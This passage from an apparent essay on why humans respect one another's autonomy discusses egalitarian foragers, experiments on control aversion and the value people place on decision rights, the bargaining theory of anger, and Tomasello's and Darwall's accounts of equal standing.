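A weak partner might do better. B depends on what Bob thinks of Alice's intentions, not on how much she can return, so if she never had anything to give, she could not disappoint him. B would stay at 1/2, and he would keep doing her favours worth more than twice what he gave up. The formula implies this, but a population with many such partners might favour a less generous rule.

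The model doesn't cover the hunter's problem, because it fixes each player's payoff in advance and Bob never has to disagree with Alice about what is good for her. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues recognise that real people have different tastes. They speculate that players who cooperated only with people of similar tastes might begin to moralise about those tastes, much as the patient architects seem to have treated patience as right for everyone.

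### Do the two accounts compete?

Bargaining could have favoured the kind of mind Sotala describes. Someone who enjoys seeing others get what they want makes a good partner and doesn't have to calculate the return on every favour. Empathy would then be the proximate cause of respect, and bargaining the ultimate cause.

The accounts do compete if parental care was the ultimate cause and concern spread to other adults as a by-product. But if that concern still responds to neediness, as Batson's newspaper experiment suggests, then the weaker a man seemed, the more his neighbours would feel for him, and the readier they might be to make his decisions. Concern for adults must have lost this parental character for the empathy account to predict that weakness by itself won't reduce respect.

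The bargaining account also predicts that weak people will have less control over their own lives, but mainly because others can use them without fear of the consequences. So to tell the two accounts apart, we also need to know whether strong people manage weak ones for the weak person's good or for their own.

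## Foragers who refuse to give or take orders: fieldwork and theory to 2026

Anthropologists have lived in camps where nobody has the authority to keep a hunter off a hill. George Silberbauer, who worked among the G/wi of Botswana, wrote in 1965 that apart from obligations to senior relatives, "no man or woman yields to the superior authority of any other member" of the band (reprinted in *Primitive communism and mutual aid*). Such camps come closer to rough equality than most societies do, so they are a good place to look for the conditions the bargaining account describes. But if equality and respect occur together there, equality may have produced the respect, or people who already respected one another may have kept themselves equal.

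### What Paliyans count as disrespect

In a 1966 article on the Paliyan, foragers in the hills of south India, the anthropologist Peter Gardner described what he called "symmetric respect". Each Paliyan adult owes equal respect to every other, whereas people in a caste society mainly show respect to those who rank above them. Paliyans avoid competing, giving orders and treating anyone as an inferior, and when two people quarrel, one usually walks away.

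This is very close to respect for autonomy, because the order itself offends, even if it is a good one. A Paliyan who hid his friend's spear would presumably insult his friend, however much he cared about him. But Gardner was describing an ideal, which people don't always live up to.

Several anthropologists had expected such peaceful habits to break down when foragers settled in one place. Gardner (2000), in *Respect and Nonviolence among Recently Sedentary Paliyan Foragers*, compared a forest-oriented band with a village where Paliyans had been settled for about 150 years. The villagers had slightly fewer conflicts per person than the band, and although their conflicts were more severe, they were rarely serious. People can apparently keep these habits for generations after settling, as we would expect if respect had become a custom that no longer depended on how easily others could leave.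 However, Gardner measured conflict rather than how often people let one another decide, and the villagers may still have had somewhere else to go. He also thought changes in how the villagers treated children pointed to trouble later.

### Food, weapons and somewhere else to go

The British anthropologist James Woodburn began looking for the Hadza of northern Tanzania in 1957 and spent almost three years with them. In a 1982 article, "Egalitarian Societies", he argued that foragers like the Hadza are equal because of how they make a living. He called their economies "immediate-return" because people eat what they get within a day or so and store little. In a "delayed-return" economy, people put work into things they will benefit from later, such as boats, large traps or stored food, and hold rights over them. McCall and Widerquist (2015), in *The Evolution of Equality*, list seven features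 that Woodburn found in egalitarian societies, including sharing, the absence of political authority, and relatively equal access to the means of production and coercion. Three of these features give each person the power to refuse an order.

The first is direct access to food. Anyone can gather, and any man can learn by watching others how to make his own weapons and hunt, so nobody can tell him to obey or go hungry. Sharing protects him on days when he finds nothing. P2P Foundation's *Immediate Return vs. Delayed Return Societies* makes this point about the Yaka of the Congo basin, who share food with everyone present on the day they get it. This sharing also makes it hard for a man to rule others, because he can't withhold food from them.

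Weapons are the second condition. Woodburn noted that a Hadza man with a grievance could shoot his enemy asleep in camp or ambush him while he hunted alone, and that nobody can guard against this. This is what Hobbes meant by a secret plot. In the contest models, an attacker who stood to gain 4 or lose 10 needed to win more than 71% of the time. If a deadly weapon makes defeat fatal, and we count death as a loss of 100, he needs to win more than 96% of the time. An arrow also lets a small man beat a large one more often than he could with his fists.

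Finally, people can move. *Status does not predict stress*, a study of Hadza women, reports that Hadza camps average 30 adults and move about every six weeks. Woodburn found that the Hadza had no binding commitments to particular relatives and moved to see friends as well as to get away from disputes, according to Power's obituary *James Woodburn (1934–2022)*. The Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari, whom earlier writers called the !Kung, exchange gifts over many years with partners in other territories, who can take them in during a bad season.

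The powers to feed oneself, fight and leave work best together. Someone who could leave but not feed himself would depend on whoever took him in, and someone who could fight but never leave would face the same bully every day. Even a man with all three can only refuse orders, not make others obey his, so a leader has to persuade people.

Thomson, Lew-Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Fiercely Egalitarian*, looked for such practices in a database of ethnographies. They coded 666 observations from four African forager groups with no likely recent common ancestry. All four groups had six kinds of practice that keep people equal:

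- moving between camps;
- open access to resources and information;
- widespread sharing;
- informal leaders who cannot coerce;
- decisions by consensus;
- everyday enforcement of norms.

The group with the more delayed-return economy used fewer levelling practices than the other three, as Woodburn's theory predicts, but this compares only one group with three. The researchers chose African foragers because earlier writers had described them as among the most egalitarian in the world, so the study can show how these groups stay equal, but not how common such groups are.

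### When the camp turns on a would-be master

The American anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that allies protect a weak man from a strong neighbour, which Woodburn's conditions do not seem to do. In a 1993 article and his book *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), Boehm proposed that people in egalitarian societies form a "reverse dominance hierarchy". Among chimpanzees, a few strong animals dominate the rest, whereas in these societies the rest act together to dominate anyone who tries to rule them. Boehm thought that most people would still like to be in charge but settle for equality because they dislike being ruled even more.

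Boehm drew on reports from about four dozen small-scale societies, which included farmers and herders as well as foragers. He looked for ways people deliberately controlled leaders who overstepped. The mildest were criticism and ridicule. In some camps people mock a hunter who boasts about his kill, and mock the meat too. If a leader gives orders, they may ignore him, openly disobey or replace him. Harsher sanctions include shunning and exile, and in a few cases people kill him. Thomson and colleagues note that most sanctions demand little of the people who impose them and that exile is rare. Because ethnographers had not recorded sanctions systematically, Boehm's survey is better evidence that people use each one than of how often they do.

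In *society without strangers*, Tucker retells a killing among the !Kung. A violent man named /Twi frightened his neighbours until one of them ambushed him and shot him in the hip with a poisoned arrow. /Twi tore a woman's cheek with a spear and shot her husband in the back. The others took cover and shot at him. In the anthropologist Richard Lee's account, they kept shooting until he died, and then men and women stabbed the body with spears so that no one person was responsible for his death.

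A bully is less likely to win when people act against him together. In the contest model, a man who wins eight fights in ten gains by attacking. If others join in against him and his chance falls to three in ten, he loses 5.8 on average. But each ally risks injury and might prefer to let someone else step in. That may be why people start with ridicule, which carries little risk, and why those who killed /Twi wanted everyone to take part.

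A coalition can also protect a man too frail to fight, because a bully who orders him around may later do the same to others. It is less clear that a coalition would protect him from a friend who hides his spear out of concern for his health. People might side with the frail man if they object to bossiness itself, as Paliyans seem to, but the friend's concern for one sick man doesn't threaten people who fear only for their own freedom.

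No one man can give a good hunter orders, but the camp, acting together, can still make him play down his success and give away his meat. Thomson and colleagues call this mixture of freedom and pressure "cooperative autonomy". They think the pressure helps to preserve people's freedom over time, because it limits the inequality that would let one person coerce another. Still, Boehm's evidence is mainly about people refusing to be ruled, which they could do without objecting to ruling others.

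### Did weapons come before coalitions?

Harvey (2014), in *Early Humans' Egalitarian Politics*, objects that coalitions can't have been the original cause of equality. He argues that any coalition formed by animals that already have ranks will have ranks too, so it may replace the leader but will not abolish the position. Something else must first have made the coalition's members equal.

Harvey's candidate is the handheld weapon, an idea he takes from the primatologist Bernard Chapais. With clubs, sticks and stones, any two people could hurt each other badly, whatever their size. He calls this "balanced deterrence" and cites a saying that Lee recorded among the Bushmen when an argument was close to a fight: "we are all men and we can fight: I'm going to get my arrows."

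After that, in Harvey's model, nobody could get his way by force alone. Anyone with a plan needed a "quorum", enough willing companions to carry it out, and each of them could refuse. People therefore competed to be companions others wanted. This is much like partner choice, and in the model weapons are the reason nobody could force a partner to come back. Harvey thinks this competition drove the evolution of language and human solidarity.

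Boehm's account leaves open why the man who leads a revolt doesn't become the next master. Under this argument, he doesn't because his allies are still armed. But Harvey's claim that coalitions among unequal animals *necessarily* stay unequal is too strong, since several weak animals might repeatedly bring down whoever was on top without any of them being able to replace him. Harvey also places the change early in human evolution, which is hard to check because wooden clubs rarely survive and stones thrown at rivals look like any other stones.

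Weapons can also help the people who give orders. Chiefs and slave-owners have had armed followers, and a captive without a weapon is easier to control when everyone around him has one. Woodburn's condition was relatively equal access to weapons, and Stibbard-Hawkes (2020) puts a similar emphasis on access in the title of his chapter, *Egalitarianism and democratized access to lethal weaponry*.

### Equality as a by-product of wanting one's own way

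Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden (2025), in *Egalitarianism is not Equality*, propose calling a society egalitarian if its circumstances let most individuals secure their own status, autonomy and access to resources. They argue that anthropologists have been wrong to look for equality. No society is equal in every respect, and even groups that anthropologists call egalitarian have inequalities in seven areas: physical ability and skill, social connections, leadership, gender, age and knowledge, material wealth and land, and reproduction. People in these groups also do not consistently prefer equal outcomes.

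On this view, relative equality results from many people pursuing their own interests, and none of them has to care whether the others are equal or free. One man asks for a share of the meat because he is hungry. Another mocks a boaster because he doesn't want anyone above him, and a third leaves because he is tired of being told what to do.

Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden treat the desire to run one's own life as a basic motive, alongside the desires for food and standing. The bargaining account requires this motive, because the models of reciprocity and property showed that people would respect others' choices if those others resented being overruled. This explanation relies little on kindness and does not assume that people value anyone else's autonomy.

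Their definition also makes one claim hard to test. If "egalitarian" means that circumstances let people secure their autonomy, then people in egalitarian societies can do so by definition. To find out whether weapons, food and mobility cause people to treat one another as they do, researchers would have to measure those circumstances and that treatment separately and see whether they change together.

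In *Egalitarianism is not uniform*, a *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* commentary on the article, Meliou and Ramoglou (2026) accept the emphasis on self-interest but argue that the same circumstances give different people different opportunities. Anyone may be free to leave a camp in principle, but leaving is harder for someone with small children, a bad leg or no relatives elsewhere. Everyone may speak when a camp makes a decision, but age, gender, family and recognised skill affect who gets listened to. Meliou and Ramoglou present no new data, but their argument suggests a good test within a single camp. If respect depends on the power to refuse, people should interfere most with those who would find it hardest to leave.

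Anthropologists disagree about the cause. In her encyclopedia entry *Egalitarianism*, Laws (2022) asks whether people in such societies share certain values or whether mutual vulnerability compels them to behave this way, and she finds writers arguing for both. Some think equality depends on harsh conditions. Others emphasize that it survives well when conditions change, because each generation passes on the practices that maintain it. The settled Paliyans fit the second view.

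### What Hadza adults took in private

An experiment with the Hadza removed most of the pressure that camp-mates normally put on one another. Smith, Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues (2025) worked with 117 adults for *The 'I' in Egalitarianism*, which *PNAS Nexus* published in February 2026. The researchers had visited 11 camps in 2019, according to WSU's *Study tests notions of sharing among hunter-gatherers* (2026). Each participant saw tokens that stood for food, divided so that the participant had either more or less than another member of the camp. The participant could give tokens away, take some from the other person or leave them as they were. The choice was private, and the other person did not learn who had made it.

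Earlier experiments had usually let people give but not take. Because Hadza sharing often begins with a demand, Smith and colleagues used a game that allowed both. When participants began with more than the other person, 40.9% gave something, 30% took even more, and the remaining 29% or so changed nothing. When they began with less, 58.8% took from the other person, often more than they needed to make the shares equal. Across both situations, the most common decision was to take everything. Men and younger people were more likely to share when they had more.

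Baylor University's *Hunter-Gatherer 'Egalitarianism' Is More Complicated Than We Thought* (2026) quotes Stibbard-Hawkes as saying that the game produced equality only when the person deciding had started with less. That can happen even if few people aim for equality, because some take everything and others take nothing. He thinks real sharing works similarly. Neighbours soon tell someone with a large pile of food to hand some over.

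The results count against the idea that foragers share out of a strong private preference for fairness. They fit the explanation that people share because others demand it or local norms require it. An earlier study, which Science News describes in *The way hunter-gatherers share food shows how cooperation evolved*, found that Hadza people adjust how much they share to the norms of whichever camp they are living in. But four in ten people in the new experiment gave food away when nobody could have made them, so it doesn't show that the Hadza are selfish in general.

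The experiment is a poor test of respect for autonomy, because a Hadza man might take another man's tokens and still never think of telling him where to hunt. Many participants took food from a person who could not object or retaliate, but the tokens came from researchers, and neither person had worked for the tokens or made any plans for them.

Ordinary demand sharing also leaves more room for choice than the game did. The owner has to respond to a demand, but as Laws explains, people can refuse, or hide what they have so that nobody asks. A neighbour may press a man for meat, sometimes hard, but the man still hands it over himself. In the game, the participant took the food and the owner had no say. Participants also could not overrule another person's decision for that person's own good, as the Choice Architects in Cologne could.

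Participants who had more contact with cultures outside Hadza country were more willing to accept having less. In an interview for Spokane Public Radio's *Are people wired to be greedy or generous?* (2026), Smith said that such people don't take when they have less, and called it ironic that this leads to more inequality. They may have learned to respect other people's property, or only to put up with being poor. If equality depends on demands, as Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden think, people who stop making them could come to depend on richer neighbours and then find it harder to refuse an order.

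### Women, captives and heirs

P2P Foundation's *Hunter-Gatherers' Egalitarianism* cites Boehm's description of a system in which people use sanctions to enforce political equality "among fully adult males". In most forager societies, men own the hunting weapons. If respect depends on weapons, women should have less control over their lives than men, unless they have other ways of refusing.

Women often do have other means. Power reports from Woodburn's work that Hadza women frequently decide when a camp moves. Hadza men keep certain rituals and cuts of meat for themselves, but Woodburn found that this gave them no control over women. Women also find much of their own food and spend most of the day with each other, which makes it easier to act together. Thomson and colleagues mention rituals in some societies in which women publicly mock men's behavior. In these cases women seem to rely more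 on one another and on not needing a particular man than on dividing men, which is how Hume thought they gained rights.

Elsewhere women had less freedom. In Woodburn's delayed-return societies, men hold rights over their female relatives and can give them in marriage. He suspected that male control of marriage was linked to the change from immediate to delayed returns. Some foragers with an otherwise immediate-return economy also decide whom their relatives marry, so a woman may be free to hunt where she likes but not to choose her husband. When Lee (1982) wrote *Politics, sexual and non-sexual, in egalitarian society*, anthropologists were still arguing about how far men dominated women among foragers. The extent varies between societies, which fits the bargaining account if women's freedom rises with their power to refuse. But women may also have gained that power because men already respected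 them.

Some foragers were not egalitarian. On the Northwest Coast of North America, people who lived largely on salmon had hereditary nobles and kept war captives as slaves. They had families, friends and presumably as much capacity for empathy as anyone else. A captive far from home had no kin to avenge him, no weapon and nowhere safe to run. His owners understood that he wanted to leave. This slavery is evidence that neither foraging nor understanding what others want is enough by itself to make people respect others' wishes.

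Thomson and colleagues first searched for material on foragers all over the world. In the 400 paragraphs they coded, descriptions of some kind of hierarchy outnumbered mentions of equality, which would surprise someone who had read only about the Hadza and the Ju/'hoansi. The search used headings for status and social classes, which may have tilted the result, and the team then narrowed the study to Africa.

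### How far back does this go?

The bargaining account is about the distant past, and living foragers are uncertain guides to it. The anthropologists Manvir Singh and Luke Glowacki argued in 2022 that many present-day foragers live on poor land that farmers didn't want, and have long dealt with farming neighbours. Before agriculture, people also occupied rich coasts and river valleys, where some may have settled down, stored food and developed ranks. On this "diverse histories" view, our ancestors lived in many kinds of society, of which small, equal bands were only one.

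Woodburn had considered part of this objection. He denied that immediate-return societies were merely a product of being surrounded by stronger neighbours, and thought they were stable enough to have been common among early humans. Stability is a reason to think such societies could have lasted, but it isn't evidence of how many there were.

McCall and Widerquist argue that the Ju/'hoansi, often treated as typical foragers, are at the extreme end of a range of egalitarianism. On their account, the Ju/'hoansi's strict sharing rules, gift networks and constant levelling of boasters are ways of surviving where food is unreliable. Foragers with a steadier supply had less need of such rules, and many had only "weak" egalitarianism, with no real chiefs and small differences in wealth but little enforcement.

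The bargaining account does not require strict egalitarianism. McCall and Widerquist think weak egalitarianism may follow simply from people being able to move, feed themselves and fight, the three powers that let a person refuse an order. But the account does require that enough people had these powers for long enough to affect natural selection or lasting customs. If ranks came and went, selection may have favoured something more flexible than steady respect. People would defer to those who could resist, give orders to those who could not, and resent taking orders themselves. Boehm similarly thought that people want to dominate and hate being dominated, though only the hatred of being dominated would have protected the hunter's spear.

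## What people do when others control their decisions: experiments from 2006

The bargaining account depends on Boehm being right that people hate being dominated. If the hunter didn't mind losing a decision, his friend would have nothing to fear from hiding the spear. There is good evidence that people retaliate over goods. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. Low offers make people angry, and they reject them to punish the proposer, according to *Explaining the sex difference in depression with a unified bargaining model*. But a low offer is a loss of money, and the bargaining account holds only if people also retaliate when all they lose is a decision.

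The older idea is reactance, proposed by the American psychologist Jack Brehm in 1966. When people believe they are free to do something and someone threatens or removes that freedom, they feel an urge to get it back. One sign is that the lost option becomes more attractive. Brehm and his colleagues had students rate some records and told them they could later choose one to keep. When one of the records turned out to be unavailable, students tended to rate it more highly than before. If Brehm was right, hiding the spear would make the hunter want to climb the hill even more. But wanting to climb it does his friend no harm, and to discourage interference the hunter has to make trouble for the person who interferes.

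### A rule that takes nothing from a generous person

Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested how people respond when someone else controls their decisions. They paired participants as "principal" and "agent", and gave the agent 120 points and the principal none. The principal chose whether to require a minimum gift from the agent or leave the agent free to give any amount. For each point the agent gave up, the principal received two. Agents said in advance how much they would give in either case.

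A selfish agent gives nothing if he is free and the minimum if he isn't, so a principal who expects selfishness should always impose the minimum. This is what happened with three different minimums:

| Minimum available | Average gift from free agents | Average gift from controlled agents | Principals who imposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 | 26% |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 | 29% |
| 20 | 26.7 | 25.4 | 48% |

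An agent who meant to give 25 points can still do so when the principal rules out gifts below 5. Yet most agents gave less when the principal controlled them. Many of these agents said that control showed distrust and limited their freedom to choose.

Kosfeld and Falk tested whether the minimum had simply suggested to agents that a small gift would do. They imposed the minimum of 10 themselves, giving the principal no say. Agents gave more than when a principal had chosen the same minimum, so they were apparently reacting to the principal's decision and not only to the number.

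Giving less in response to control is a mild form of retaliation. Agents who gave less also kept more for themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that people will make sacrifices to punish someone who controls them. The bargaining account doesn't depend on such sacrifices, because withholding help is one of the main threats it describes.

People also have less to fear from someone's resentment when they can dictate almost everything that person does than when they can interfere only a little. In the experiment, trusting the agent instead of imposing a minimum made a large difference to the principal's earnings when the minimum was 5 and very little when it was 20. A principal who could impose a minimum of 60 would receive at least 120 points however angry the agent was, compared with about 50 from a typical agent left free to choose.

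### Did the result hold up?

In 2012 Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner published four repetitions of the experiment with the minimums of 5 and 10, using 476 participants from different groups of students. Their results largely conflicted with the original. Some agents did give less because the principal controlled them, but these hidden costs were mostly too small to outweigh what principals gained from the minimum.

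Experiments on different groups of people may get different results without either being wrong. An agent is control-averse if he gives more when he is free than when he is controlled. Suppose that control-averse agents give 30 points when free and 10 when a principal imposes a minimum of 10, while everyone else gives nothing when free and 10 when controlled. If a share p of agents is control-averse, agents give 30p on average when free and 10 when controlled, so the principal earns more by leaving them free only when p is above 1/3. Free agents give an average of 12 points in a group where 40% are control-averse, but only 6 where 20% are. Control is the better choice for the principal in the second group, although each control-averse agent there resents it just as much.

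Whether trust is worthwhile also depends on how much the agents can give. If control-averse agents could give no more than 12 points even when free, p would have to exceed 5/6 before trust was worthwhile. The weak partner in the models of reciprocity has the same problem. He may hate being controlled as much as anyone, but the other person loses very little when he gives less in response.

Later experimenters found that people mind some kinds of control less. When two people had an informal agreement, a minimum imposed on one of them again reduced his effort, but the hidden cost disappeared if the minimum bound both. Hidden costs were also smaller when the minimum protected money that already belonged to the principal, or when it was not aimed at one particular agent. So people may object mainly to someone who restricts them without accepting any restriction himself, or without a good reason.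 A camp rule that nobody hunts on the hill after rain might therefore anger the hunter less than a friend who decides on his own to stop him.

The repetitions weaken the common argument that employers should trust employees because control backfires. They weaken the bargaining account less, since it requires only that enough people resent control and have some way to act on it. But they mean we can't assume that people have a fixed tendency to resent control that is strong enough to protect everyone's decisions. In some groups of students, resentment would not have made it a bad idea to impose even a minimum of 5 points out of 120.

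### What people give up to stay in charge

A person may want to keep control of a decision simply because he expects to decide better than anyone else. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) tried to separate this practical reason from the wish to decide for its own sake.

In the first part of their experiment, the person with the decision right chose a project and how much effort to put into it. More effort cost that person more money but made the project more likely to succeed. The participant who started with the right could keep it or let a partner decide. He also set a minimum effort for his partner, and the right passed to the partner only if the partner put in at least that much. If he cares only about what he earns, he should set the minimum where giving up the decision is exactly as good for him as keeping it.

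Each of the two situations is in effect a lottery, with some chance of a larger payment and some of a smaller one. In the second part, the researchers showed the participant both lotteries, without any decision about projects, and found out what guaranteed sum he considered as good as each. Someone who had cared only about earnings should value the two lotteries equally, because his own minimum was supposed to make them equally good to him.

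Most participants did not value the two lotteries equally. On average, they valued the lottery that came with giving up the decision about 17% more highly than the one that came with keeping it. If keeping control was worth 100 points to them, they required a deal worth about 117 before they would let someone else decide. Comparing two valuations by the same person largely removes the effect of their attitude to risk. And because participants set the minimum themselves, they didn't have to guess how hard their partners would work.

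So people seem to mind losing a decision even when they lose nothing else, as both the bargaining account and the empathy account had to assume. In the contest models, owners fight harder for things they value more, so people who put this extra value on their own decisions would be harder to manage. A friend who cared only about the hunter's welfare would also have to count losing the decision as a loss to him. But at 17%, a large enough benefit can outweigh that loss, and avoiding a broken leg is presumably worth more than that to a hunter.

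The size of the effect also depends on the setting. In a later experiment, teams that reached decisions smoothly put much less intrinsic value on decision rights than individuals did, often close to none, but teams whose members disagreed while deciding put a very high value on them. Treating the 17% as a constant of human nature would be a mistake, especially when describing people who make most of their decisions with others.

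Besides, the experiment measures how much participants valued their own control, which a tyrant might also value very highly. It doesn't show whether they would let anyone else have control.

### Anger as a way of bargaining

None of this explains why people came to feel this way. Sell, Tooby and Cosmides (2009), in *Formidability and the logic of human anger*, proposed that natural selection shaped anger as a means of bargaining. An angry person threatens to do harm or stop helping in order to make the other person treat him better in future. They call this the recalibrational theory, because anger is supposed to recalibrate how much weight the other person gives to the angry person's welfare.

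The theory calls that weight the welfare trade-off ratio. If a friend's ratio towards the hunter is 0.5, he values a gain to the hunter half as much as an equal gain to himself. He helps when the ratio multiplied by the hunter's benefit is greater than what he gives up. The same ratio applies to harm. Suppose a neighbour burns the hunter's bow for firewood, and the bow is worth 6 to the hunter while the fire is worth 1 to the neighbour. He would do this knowingly only if his ratio was below 1/6. If he is freezing and the fire is worth 5 to him, burning the bow shows only that his ratio is below 5/6.

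The theory therefore predicts that, for the same harm, people get angrier when the offender gains less. This is surprising because someone who cares about equal shares should get angrier the more the offender gains. People should also get angrier about greater harm, and about harm aimed at them in particular.

*The grammar of anger* (Sell, Sznycer and colleagues, 2017) reports 23 experiments in six cultures, including the Shuar of Ecuador, in which people responded as the theory predicts. So did the 225 Brazilians in a replication, *Comparing predictions of anger in conflict situations* (Righi and Silva Júnior, 2025). Psychopathy and a manipulative personality were weak predictors of how angry people became. Narcissism predicted more anger, but only about harm aimed at a particular victim. These are good tests of what makes people angry, but participants only read about imaginary offences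 and reported how they would feel, so the tests don't show whether their anger would have improved anyone's behaviour.

### Strong men and short tempers

If anger is a bargaining tool, people with more bargaining power should use it more. Among the US students in the 2009 study, men with greater upper-body strength were more prone to anger, felt entitled to better treatment and reported winning more of their conflicts. Strength didn't have this effect among women, but women who considered themselves attractive showed the same pattern as the strong men. Sell and colleagues argue that attractive women can withhold more because they have more to offer.

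Stronger men also favoured military force more than weaker men did, although one student's strength makes no difference to an army. UC Santa Barbara's *UCSB Study Links Strength and Beauty to Anger, Pro-War Attitudes* reports the researchers' view that the mind still works as it did when conflicts involved a handful of men and each man's strength could decide the result. If so, people can keep reacting to power long after doing so stops being useful, and a habit of leaving other people's decisions alone could also outlast its original benefits.

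The correlations have other possible explanations. Combative men may lift more weights, and a woman who thinks highly of her looks may think highly of herself in general. Among the Aka, foragers of central Africa, researchers used people's reputations among their peers instead of their descriptions of themselves. Stronger people had a reputation for anger, and people with that reputation also had one for violence. *Strength is negatively associated with depression* reports that a range of studies in Western and non-Western groups connect strength with anger. But not every test has found the connection. In one, men's build was unrelated to how easily they said they became angry, although observers could tell from their physiques who was likely to use aggression to get his way.

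The theory predicts that weaker people will be slower to show anger, for much the same reasons that Eswaran and Neary gave about hopeless claims to property. Resentment may therefore not protect everybody, because the people who most need protection from other people's plans may be the least likely to object to them.

### Why be angry with a friend who means well?

The theory of anger also does not easily explain anger at a friend who hides the spear for the hunter's own good. The friend gets up before dawn and risks a quarrel, with nothing to gain for himself. His welfare trade-off ratio towards the hunter must be high, and a high ratio is supposed to calm people down. Righi and Silva Júnior found that offenders facing someone angry prefer to plead that the harm was small, that they needed the benefit badly or that they didn't know who would suffer. "I did it because I care about you" is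 a stronger claim than any of these, but many adults would find it infuriating.

One answer is that the hunter resents learning that his friend, who values his welfare, gives little weight to his judgement. The agents who complained of distrust seem to have minded something similar, although their principals were after money and weren't trying to help them. The bargaining theory can explain respect for autonomy only if people demand that others give weight to their judgement as well as their welfare. A proponent could argue that people who start managing a man for his own good soon do it for their own benefit, so those who objected early did better. This is plausible, but the experiments on anger didn't test it.

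Even if people do resent well-meant control, avoiding it for fear of their resentment isn't the same as respecting their choices. Most principals in Kosfeld and Falk's experiment left their agents free when the minimum was small. They may have respected the agents' choices, or they may have guessed, correctly, that freedom would bring them more points. The experiment can't distinguish these motives because both lead to the same decision. Experimenters could help distinguish them by fixing in advance what each agent would give above any minimum, so that resentment could no longer reduce the gift, and telling the principal they had done so. A principal who still left the agent free would be giving up points to do it.

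The Choice Architects in Cologne had nothing to fear from the Choosers, and many still left every option available. The experiment doesn't show where their restraint came from. To test whether fear of resentment can turn into respect, researchers would have to place people in groups with or without the power to punish interference, then give everyone power over a person who would never find out. If people from the groups with punishment interfered less, that would be evidence that restraint learned under threat can outlast the threat. None of these experiments has this design, and even a positive result would concern learning within a lifetime, which is only an analogy for natural selection.

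Habit might keep people from meddling even where they have nothing to fear. But a friend who leaves the spear alone only from habit may see no reason to continue once someone points out that the hunter is too old to object. He would have a reason if he thought the hunter's anger was justified. To think that, he has to go beyond predicting the anger and judge that he would be angry too in the hunter's place, and would be right to be. This judgment resembles that of Smith's bystander, who shares the victim's resentment, and it requires the friend to see the hunter as someone with the same standing as himself.

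## Working together as equals: Tomasello's interdependence account

The psychologist Michael Tomasello thinks people came to see one another as equals through getting food together. He set out this interdependence account with four colleagues in 2012, and at greater length in his book *A Natural History of Human Morality* (2016). In his account, early humans first came to depend on foraging together in small parties, which changed how partners saw each other. Much later, people extended the attitudes they had held toward hunting partners to everyone in their cultural group.

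### Why a hunter needs a partner

Tomasello, Melis and colleagues (2012), in *Two Key Steps in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*, compare early foraging to a game called the stag hunt. Two men are each after hares, which a man can catch alone. A stag would feed both of them much better, but they can catch it only if both give up the hares. The numbers here are an illustration:

| | Other goes for the stag | Other goes for hares |
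|---|---|---|
| **Goes for the stag** | 3, 3 | 0, 1 |
| **Goes for hares** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the exchange of favours, a man who met his partner only once did better by refusing, whatever the partner did. In the stag hunt, he does better by joining in, as long as his partner does too. He gets nothing if he goes for the stag alone, so he should go only if he thinks his partner is more than 1/3 likely to come.

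Chimpanzees that hunt monkeys together risk less, because the fruit they leave behind will still be there. If a failed hunt leaves a chimpanzee with 0.9 of the food it would have had by staying with the fruit, hunting is worthwhile when the chance of being joined is above about 1/20. Tomasello and colleagues think early humans had more to lose, so partners did better if they first made sure they shared a goal and both knew it.

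Tomasello's best guess is that by about 400,000 years ago people got most of their food by working together and had few other ways to get it. Each person then had a stake in keeping possible partners alive and well. If s is the size of that stake, helping someone is worthwhile when sB > C, where B is the benefit to the person helped and C is what the helper gives up. If s is 0.5 and treating a partner's injured leg is worth 10 to the partner, the helper gains as long as he gives up less than 5, even if the partner never returns the favour. He only needs the partner to come on the next hunt, which the partner will want to do anyway.

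Like reciprocity, interdependence gives a friend a reason to hide the hunter's spear as well as to treat his leg, so it explains concern for partners better than respect for their choices. Tomasello explains the move from concern to respect by what partners learned about each other while they worked.

### From interchangeable roles to equal shares

Suppose one man chases an antelope towards another, who spears it. Each has to do his part properly or both go hungry, and they could swap roles tomorrow. Tomasello and colleagues think humans see such a task as a set of roles that anyone could fill. When young children switch roles in a joint task, they already know what to do from watching their partner, while chimpanzees seemingly don't.

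Tomasello (2018) argues in *Precís of a natural history of human morality* that partners who needed each other, and could have done each other's jobs, came to regard themselves as equally deserving of the food, and anyone who hadn't taken part as deserving none. Before setting out, each partner pledged to do his part and accepted that whoever failed would deserve blame, even if it was himself. Tomasello thinks guilt began as a way of joining one's partner in condemning oneself.

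Among modern humans, some 150,000 years ago, what partners expected of each other became norms for the whole group. Populations grew and groups competed, so people had to cooperate with members of their own group whom they hardly knew. They came to treat group life as one large joint activity.

The weakest step in Tomasello's account is the move from interchangeable roles to equal shares. A strong man can take most of the meat even if he knows that his partner could do his job. Tomasello accepts that recognizing this equivalence is not yet a moral attitude, so something else must have made partners act on it.

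### The authority to make a demand

Part of his answer comes from the American philosopher Stephen Darwall, who asked what it is to owe something to another person. In one of Darwall's examples, someone is standing on your foot. You might get him to move by making him feel sorry that you are in pain, or you might demand that he get off. If he moves because you are entitled to demand it, he acts on what Darwall calls a second-personal reason. In *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, Darwall (2007) connects rights, moral responsibility and respect for persons to such reasons.

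Second-personal standing is the authority to make such a demand and to hold the other person to it. This authority is different from power, since a slave has it against his owner even if nobody will enforce it.

Suppose the hunter wakes up, sees his friend carrying off the spear and tells him to put it back. If the friend is acting only from concern, he learns from the order that the hunter is upset and weighs that against a broken leg. If he accepts the hunter's standing to give the order, he has a reason to put the spear back that doesn't depend on whether the hunter will be better off. The empathy account had no rule for choosing between the hunter's wishes tonight and his regrets next month. Standing provides one, because whoever has authority over the decision gets to make it.

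That still leaves open what the hunter has authority over. In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), Darwall says the moral community demands that people follow principles that free and rational people, deciding as equals, could not reasonably reject. Such people might agree that each adult should judge the risks to his own body, but they might also agree to stop one another from making fatal mistakes. So people who accept each other as equals can still disagree about whether to return the spear.

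In a note in his reply to Tomasello, Darwall gives an example closer to the hunter's case. He says that if he started walking next to you without your consent, as if the two of you were out for a walk together, he would have "presumptuously violated your authority". By the same reasoning, the friend can't make the trip up the hill a joint project just by caring how it turns out.

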